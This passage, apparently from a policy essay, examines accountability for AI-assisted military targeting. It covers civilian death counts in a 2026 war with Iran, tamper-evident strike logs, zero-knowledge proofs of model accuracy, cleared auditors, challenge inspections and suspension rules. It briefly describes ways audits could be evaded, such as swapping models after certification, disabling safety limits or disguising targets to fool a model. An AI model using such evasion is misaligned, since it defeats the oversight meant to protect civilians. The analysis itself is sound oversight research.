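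Without this record, investigators also can't compare strikes that used software with those that didn't. Suppose they visit 200 sites and find that 20 strikes killed civilians. Software helped choose half of the targets, but nobody will say which half, and they can't tell from the site visits how many of the 20 deadly strikes were in it. If 15 were, strikes that used software killed civilians three times as often as the others; if only five were, a third as often.

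One entry per strike would be enough to make the comparison, and outsiders would have a reason to trust the entry if the log were tamper-evident. The military can evidently label such material, since Airwars reports that by 2025 the intelligence agency that took over Maven had a standard notice for products made with AI.

### Counting deaths in Iran

The United States and Israel claimed to have hit about 4,000 targets in the first four days of the 2026 war with Iran. By Airwars's count, reported by WDEF, that was more than the coalition hit in its first six months against ISIS. Airwars's *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) lists at least 130 incidents of civilian harm by 23 March. Its partner Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA) recorded at least 1,443 civilian deaths over the same weeks. According to Shoker and Dorsey, Airwars's June overview of the first 40 days documented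 nearly 1,700 civilian deaths.

Central Command acknowledged much less civilian harm than people reported. In May its head, Admiral Cooper, told senators there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions", which was the inquiry into the Minab school strike. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) contrasts this with Airwars's finding that people reported civilian harm on every day of the war until the ceasefire of 8 April.

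Airwars and HRA counted harm from both Israeli and American strikes, while Cooper was referring to open investigations into American strikes, so the figures measure slightly different things. But if American forces had caused only a tenth of the 130 incidents, there would still have been 13 to investigate. According to *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026), Cooper also said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and he dismissed those reports. Being unable to corroborate them would justify leaving them open, but not dismissing them.

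Outside counts of the campaign's dead also disagree, mainly about who was a civilian. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* gives HRA's count of at least 3,636 dead, of whom 1,701 were civilians, 1,221 were military and 714 were of unknown status. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) gives more than twice as many deaths but far fewer civilian ones. Civilians make up 13.5 per cent of the dead in Hengaw's count and between 47 and 66 per cent in HRA's, depending on how many of the unknown cases were civilians. The two counts could therefore lead to very different conclusions about how well the strikes distinguished fighters from civilians. Even Hengaw's lower count of civilian deaths is several times the toll at Minab.

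### The military's objections and the replies

In 2017 Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, argued that its critics "often rely on scant information phoned in or posted by questionable sources". The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025, makes a milder version of this argument. It accepts that outside reports can be valuable, but says they can be incomplete or inaccurate on their own, and that only the military has the planning data and intelligence. It also warns of disinformation. Its count excludes civilians who lost their legal protection by taking part in the fighting.

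Military footage may show something outside investigators miss, such as a man firing a rifle whom his neighbours remember as a shopkeeper. But the military often lacks the evidence that outsiders collect. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who ran the air campaign when Khan and Gopal visited his base, told them that getting at the truth required "a combination of both". The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed in three strikes in Yemen in 2025. The units responsible did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the area was contested. The Yemen Data Project, cited by The Intercept, counted at least 238 deaths. Fifteen other incidents were still under assessment, so the gap may narrow.

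The official standard can also make the count of civilian deaths too low or too high. The military counts an incident only if it was "more likely than not" that civilians came to harm. Suppose it has ten reports of one death each, and each report is 40 per cent likely to be true. It would count no deaths, although about four people had probably died. If each report were 60 per cent likely to be true, it would count ten deaths when the best estimate was six. When the military doesn't visit strike sites, more true reports lack the evidence to meet the standard.

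To address the charge of insufficient information, Khan and Gopal sent the coalition names, photographs and witnesses' contact details for every allegation within 360 metres of a logged strike. They did this more than a month before publication, but Khan told Airwars that the coalition did not respond about any of the allegations.

Other challenges have succeeded, but slowly. Civil society groups persuaded US Africa Command to reopen its assessment of a 2018 strike in Somalia, and in 2025 the command acknowledged a third death, that of a teenage boy. Outsiders have also cleared American forces of strikes for which the Pentagon had accepted responsibility. The Intercept (2021) and Airwars checked 11 such strikes and found that American forces had not carried out nine of them.

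Khan's criticism has since become harsher, and Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026) reports her view that the Pentagon still lies about civilian deaths. Her files are stronger evidence that the military did not look for civilian deaths than that it lied about them. However, The Times also found that the military had concealed a 2019 strike in Syria that killed dozens of civilians.

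### What site visits cannot measure

A survey of deaths measures the harm strikes cause, which is different from how often they hit the wrong target. It includes people killed next door when a bomb hits the right target, but leaves out a strike on the wrong house when nobody is home.

Airwars's records also miss deaths that nobody reports. When Khan compared the strikes in central Qaiyara with these records, she was certain of at least two matches, although 13 strikes there had killed civilians. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many deaths are missing by comparing two lists of names. If one list has 1,000 names, another has 800 and 400 appear on both, the second list contains 40 per cent of the people on the first. If it also contains 40 per cent of all the dead, the total is 800 / 0.4 = 2,000, or 600 more than the 1,400 people on the two lists. The lists have to be independent, though,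 and deaths that make the news tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low.

Wrong rejections are even harder to find, because there is no strike site to inspect when an operator refuses a correct proposal or a program overlooks a rocket launcher. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, 300 of them wrong, and careful reviewers reject 250 of the wrong ones and 100 of the right ones. The air force then attacks 650 targets, 50 of them by mistake. The attacks would be the same if a much better program proposed only those 650 targets and reviewers approved them all. Investigators who visited every site could find that about 8 per cent of the strikes were mistakes, but they could not tell whether the software or the reviewers had kept the rate that low. For that they would need the list of rejected proposals, which only the military could have.

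## Proposals for checking a secret system without revealing it

An army has reason to keep a list of rejected proposals secret, because it might expose an informant. With a copy of the targeting model, an enemy could photograph a launcher under many kinds of cover, run the pictures through the model and use whichever cover fooled it. The test images would show what the army's sensors can see, and with a list of the model's failures, the enemy wouldn't have to search for them. But outsiders often want to know only whether software proposed a target, what the operator saw, or how often labels of that kind are right. Several proposed methods are meant to answer such questions while keeping the model secret.

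### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, looked for a way to verify a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. The two physicists wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour such a ban. They thought inspectors could not enforce it by examining software, since a software switch might be enough to make a remotely operated weapon autonomous. They proposed to check individual attacks afterwards:

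1. The operator's console stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a device on the console computes a hash of the last stretch of this record. A hash is a short string that a public formula derives from a file. If anyone changes a single bit of the file, the hash no longer matches, and nobody can work out the file from the hash.
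3. The device stores the hash with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design would be public. A second box on the weapon receives the hash and records when the weapon fires.
4. The army keeps the record itself. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit now and then, check the boxes and copy the hashes and times.
5. After a suspicious attack, the organisation asks for the record. The army reveals the relevant details, and the inspectors check them against the hash.

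The last step needs refining, because checking a hash of the whole record requires the whole record. The army could split the record into 1,024 pieces, hash each piece, and then hash the results in pairs until one hash remained. To disclose a single piece, it would show that piece and ten other hashes, from which anyone could recompute the final hash. It would also have to add random characters to each piece before hashing it, or an outsider could guess a short entry such as "approved", hash the guess and see whether it matched.

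Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the hashes would get only "strings of gibberish". However, the times would show an enemy when and how often the force fires. The army could reduce this risk by handing over the times some months late.

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack, and the two boxes together show that the order came before the shot. Neither shows that the record was true when the console made it. If a database lists a school as a military facility, the console will seal that false entry. The sealed record would still show what the officer saw and for how long. Such a record could also have shown whether software had helped to choose a target in the strikes that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, which Central Command could not say.

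The scheme covers only the moments before an attack, which is not enough for decision-support software. At Minab the important mistakes came months or years earlier. A useful log would also have to seal a record each time someone created, changed, reviewed, approved or rejected a target. Küsters and Conradie (2026) propose part of this in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper for the think tank Centrum für Europäische Politik. They would make tamper-proof targeting logs a minimum condition for using such systems, and would prohibit systems that leave no trail from the software's output to a human decision.

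An army could also attack from a console that has no recording box. Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose registering every remotely operated weapon. Their later post, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds routine inspections of the places where armed forces develop, store and use these weapons. The rules would also have to count a missing record against the army, because otherwise losing the record would be the easiest way to avoid an inquiry.

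### Proving a score without showing the model

A sealed record covers one attack, so it does not show how often the software is right. A zero-knowledge proof might show this, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the statement could be that a particular secret model labelled 380 of 400 test pictures correctly.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for language models. The auditor first decides how to score the model and which scores would pass. The model's owner then commits to the model by sending a string that, like a hash, fixes the model's contents without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test material only after this, so the owner cannot adjust the model to suit it. The owner runs the test and returns the score with a proof, which the auditor can check in under half a second.

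The proof relies on a fact about polynomials. A model's output comes from a very long series of additions and multiplications, and one can restate the claim that the owner did them correctly as a claim that certain polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the auditor picks one of *p* points at random after the owner has committed, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

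*d* / *p*.

These systems use values of *p* around 2²⁵⁴, so even with a degree in the millions, the owner has practically no chance of cheating successfully. The proof repeats such checks layer by layer, from the model's output back to its input. Random masks keep the revealed values from giving away the weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

Producing a proof takes far longer than running the model. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) gives proof times for a wide range of models on one large server. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) splits each proof into parts that a machine can work on in parallel. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives times for a third system, zkPyTorch.

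| Model | Parameters | One proof covers | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (says what a picture shows) | About 15 million | One picture | 2.2 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| VGG16 | About 15 million | One picture | 21 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 (same task) | 25.6 million | One picture | 1 hour 45 minutes | Chen and colleagues |
| RetinaNet (finds and labels objects in a picture) | 34 million | One picture | 14 hours 44 minutes | Chen and colleagues |
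| GPT-2 (language) | 117 million | 64 tokens (words or parts of words) | 31 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2 (language) | 7 billion | One token | 44 minutes | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-3 (language) | 8 billion | One token | 2 minutes 30 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| Largest model in the study (language) | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 2 minutes 11 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

The times come from different hardware, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. Liang and colleagues estimated the last figure from separate timings of the main operations on artificial inputs, rather than timing one complete proof.

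RetinaNet is the closest of these to software that searches drone images for vehicles. Proving its score on 300 pictures would take one such server about 184 days, or a hundred servers about two days. An army could do that once for each version of a model, but it could not wait 15 hours for a proof before acting on a detection. Proofs are also slow for language models. Sanjaya and colleagues found that an older system took 148 seconds to prove a response that GPT-2 had produced in less than a tenth of a second. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, concludes that such proofs still need research and development for the largest models. None of the four vendors the review examined sells them.

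Faster checks exist, but they give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds, while its own method takes milliseconds because the owner opens only one path through the network. Each opening shows the checker the weights along that path, which an army would want to hide.

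### What a proved score leaves open

A proof establishes that the model agreed with the test labels, even if those labels are wrong. Suppose a model agrees with 380 of 400 labels, each of which is either "military" or "civilian", and 40 of the labels are wrong. The proved score is 95 per cent, but the true score could be as low as 85 per cent if the model agreed with all 40 wrong labels. If the army's test labels counted civil defence workers as militants, as Lavender's training data reportedly did, the proof would count the model as correct whenever it did the same.

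The mix of test cases matters as much as the labels. On a test set of half fighters and half civilians, the program from the imaginary town would have a precision of about 95 per cent instead of 27 per cent, and the owner could honestly prove that figure.

The test data also has to be new to the model's owner. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could earn a certified accuracy above 99 per cent on a test set its owner knew in advance and still score below 30 per cent on fresh data. Under Liang and colleagues' procedure, the owner sees the test material after committing, so the auditor cannot reuse it for the next version. For a targeting model, this means collecting and labelling several hundred new pictures for each version.

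The model in use may also differ from the one that passed the check. Sanjaya and colleagues worry that a company might quietly substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer asked for. An army might change its model simply by installing an update. Küsters and Conradie similarly note that someone could disable built-in safety limits after an audit. Even if nobody changes the model, the proof usually covers a rounded copy of it, because the method needs whole numbers. Rounding had a small effect in Chen and colleagues' tests, where ResNet-50 scored 76.0 per cent instead of 76.5.

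Sealed records could close much of this gap. After a disputed strike, the army could prove that the committed model gave a particular label to the picture in the sealed record. The proof could take fifteen hours to produce without delaying an inquiry that starts weeks after the attack.

Finally, the proof hides the model but reveals its score, which is sometimes the information that needs protecting. A score for how well the program recognises launchers under netting, for example, would be valuable to an enemy. Only an overall figure is reasonably safe to publish, so someone trusted has to look at the detailed results.

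### Auditors with clearance and a right to publish

That person also has to build the test, since a realistic one needs pictures from the army's own sensors. Küsters and Conradie propose several such roles for the European Union. Member states would have to tell a body with security clearance about targeting errors to which AI contributed, much as airlines report safety incidents. The reports would go into an anonymised database, open to parliamentary overseers and, in redacted form, to independent researchers. Defence ministries would also give classified briefings to members of the European Parliament, who could then publish a yearly assessment of whether human control was meaningful.

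The briefings would be voluntary, and the ministry would choose what to show. To check an accuracy claim like Lavender's 90 per cent, auditors would need a law that let them enter the offices, copy records, question staff and draw their own sample. They would also need a budget that the defence ministry could not cut, which the US test office lacks.

The auditors could publish a very short verdict, which might give the army's claim, their own range for the true figure, the size and period of the sample, and the number of cases they could not decide. A statement that the army claims 90 per cent accuracy and the auditors could confirm only 70 to 80 per cent would be useful to a court, especially where the government can keep secret evidence out of a lawsuit altogether.

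Cleared auditors can examine things that a proof cannot cover, such as who wrote the labels, what counted as a militant and how long officers looked at each file. They can also settle questions of fact that outsiders get wrong. Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude had identified the Minab school as a target. The public evidence doesn't establish this, but an auditor with access to the logs, if they exist, could have answered the question.

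Under this arrangement, the public has to take the auditors' word, and auditors who depend on a ministry for their clearance may hesitate to embarrass it. Parliament or a court could appoint the auditors for fixed terms, and the law could let any auditor who disagreed with the verdict publish a dissent. This would help, but outsiders still could not repeat the work, whereas Postol's critics were able to examine the same news footage he had used.

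### Challenge inspection

National auditors depend on their own government's laws, which offer little to a foreign state whose citizens have died. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* contains a stronger procedure. Under Article IX, any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory to resolve a suspicion that the other has broken the treaty. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty, can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if three quarters of the council's members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The host must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival at the point of entry. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, an observer from the requesting state or a third state may accompany the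 inspectors.

Once inside, the inspectors work under "managed access", which protects secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask the inspectors to pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present, so that a company's recipes stay secret. A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to show another way that it has complied.

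Some of this would also work well for targeting software. Inspectors could attach a device with a public design that compares the installed program with the version the army committed to and displays only "match" or "no match". If 10 of an army's 100 consoles ran a different version, inspectors who checked 20 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. But chemicals leave traces on walls and in soil, whereas staff can replace a program in minutes. A host with the right to log off its computers could also use that right to prevent a software inspection. A treaty on targeting would have to remove the right and let inspectors give much shorter notice.

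Such an inspection could show which software was installed on the day and whether the sealed records existed, but not how accurate the system was or whether a strike was lawful.

The chemical weapons treaty's procedure has a discouraging record. No member requested a challenge inspection in the first five years after the treaty took effect in 1997, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it, and none appears to have requested one since. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of bombing Syrian sites. More recently, inspectors have gained access in Syria by agreement. OPCW (2026) describes a visit to a location with undeclared items. Inspectors and the Syrian authorities postponed the visit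 in 2025 because it was not safe, and it took place after Syria sent the necessary security information in January 2026.

Governments probably hesitate to request an inspection because the request can expose their intelligence sources, and because an inspection that finds nothing is embarrassing. The right to request one may still deter some violations even if no one uses it. But only states hold this right, so a bereaved family would have to persuade its government to act.

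### Suspending a system after grave harm

All of these procedures take time, and the army can keep using the software in the meantime. Hudson, a political analyst writing in Foreign Policy in Focus, proposes a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in comparable missions, start an independent review of the data and the approval process, and require the government to explain the system's role publicly. He compares it to the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new features once its service has failed too often. He notes that the Red Cross has also recommended re-testing or suspending AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality. A House committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development, but it contains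 no automatic pause.

The main merit of the stop rule is that it gives the army a reason to report its findings promptly, since it would lose the use of the software until it did. Without such a rule, the Pentagon could withhold its findings on Minab for months without losing the use of anything.

Whether a suspension saves lives depends on what replaces the software. If a program's proposals lead to mistakes in 5 per cent of strikes and analysts working alone make mistakes in 8 per cent, suspending the program would raise the number of mistakes over 1,000 strikes from 50 to 80. But if the analysts could prepare only 500 strikes in the same time, the number would fall to 40. A fast system can therefore do more harm than people even if it is more accurate, though the army would argue that the 500 additional strikes served a purpose.

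Hudson does not specify who decides whether evidence is credible, and an enemy would have reason to invent some. The threshold also matters, because people reported civilian harm so often during the war with Iran that turning the software off after every report might have kept it off throughout. Restricting the rule to comparable missions makes it more workable. After Minab, for example, a commission could have halted attacks on fixed sites with old database entries while allowing attacks on launchers that a drone had seen that hour.

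### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a country's law combines these proposals. In May its army destroys a workshop in a foreign town and kills six people. A spokesman says the workshop made drones, but the owner's sister says it made furniture.

The law lets anyone who has lost a relative or property complain, whatever their nationality, and lets an organisation complain on their behalf. The sister has to give the place, the date and a reason to think the building was civilian, so she sends photographs and tax receipts. She does not have to show that software was involved, because she has no way to know. A commission of judges and security-cleared auditors, appointed by parliament, decides the case.

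| Day | What happens | What the sister learns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The commission finds the complaint credible and suspends the army's program for proposing workshops in that province | Her case is open and the suspension has begun |
| 20 | The army hands over the sealed record, and the hash matches | The program proposed the building, and an officer approved the strike after 40 seconds without a second source |
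| 25 | The army proves that its certified model gave the sealed picture the label "drone workshop" | The mistake did not come from an untested version |
| 90 | Auditors investigate 200 other buildings with the same label and find that 142 were drone workshops | Precision was 71 per cent, give or take 6 points, and the army had claimed 94 |
| 100 | The commission gives its decision | A summary of the reasons, and what the army must do |

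The sister never sees the picture, the model or the officer's name. The auditors also withhold what misled the program, because an enemy could use it to make a drone workshop look like a furniture maker's. They do publish the reason for the gap between 94 and 71 per cent. Half the buildings in the certification test were drone workshops, while most workshops in the province are ordinary ones.

The commission finds that the officer could have checked the local business register in a few minutes, and that the army therefore failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. It orders compensation and a correction of the published figure. It cannot convict anyone, so it sends the file to a military prosecutor. The suspension ends when a new version passes a fresh test with a realistic mix of buildings, or when the army requires a second source for every workshop.

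The case could go wrong on day 20. If the army says it has no record, the commission treats the missing record as evidence against the army and decides on what the sister has supplied. If the army refuses to cooperate, her own government could demand a challenge inspection, provided both states had joined a treaty that allowed one. But her government might choose not to, to protect its relations with the other country. She would then have to rely on journalists, satellite images and her brother's tax receipts.
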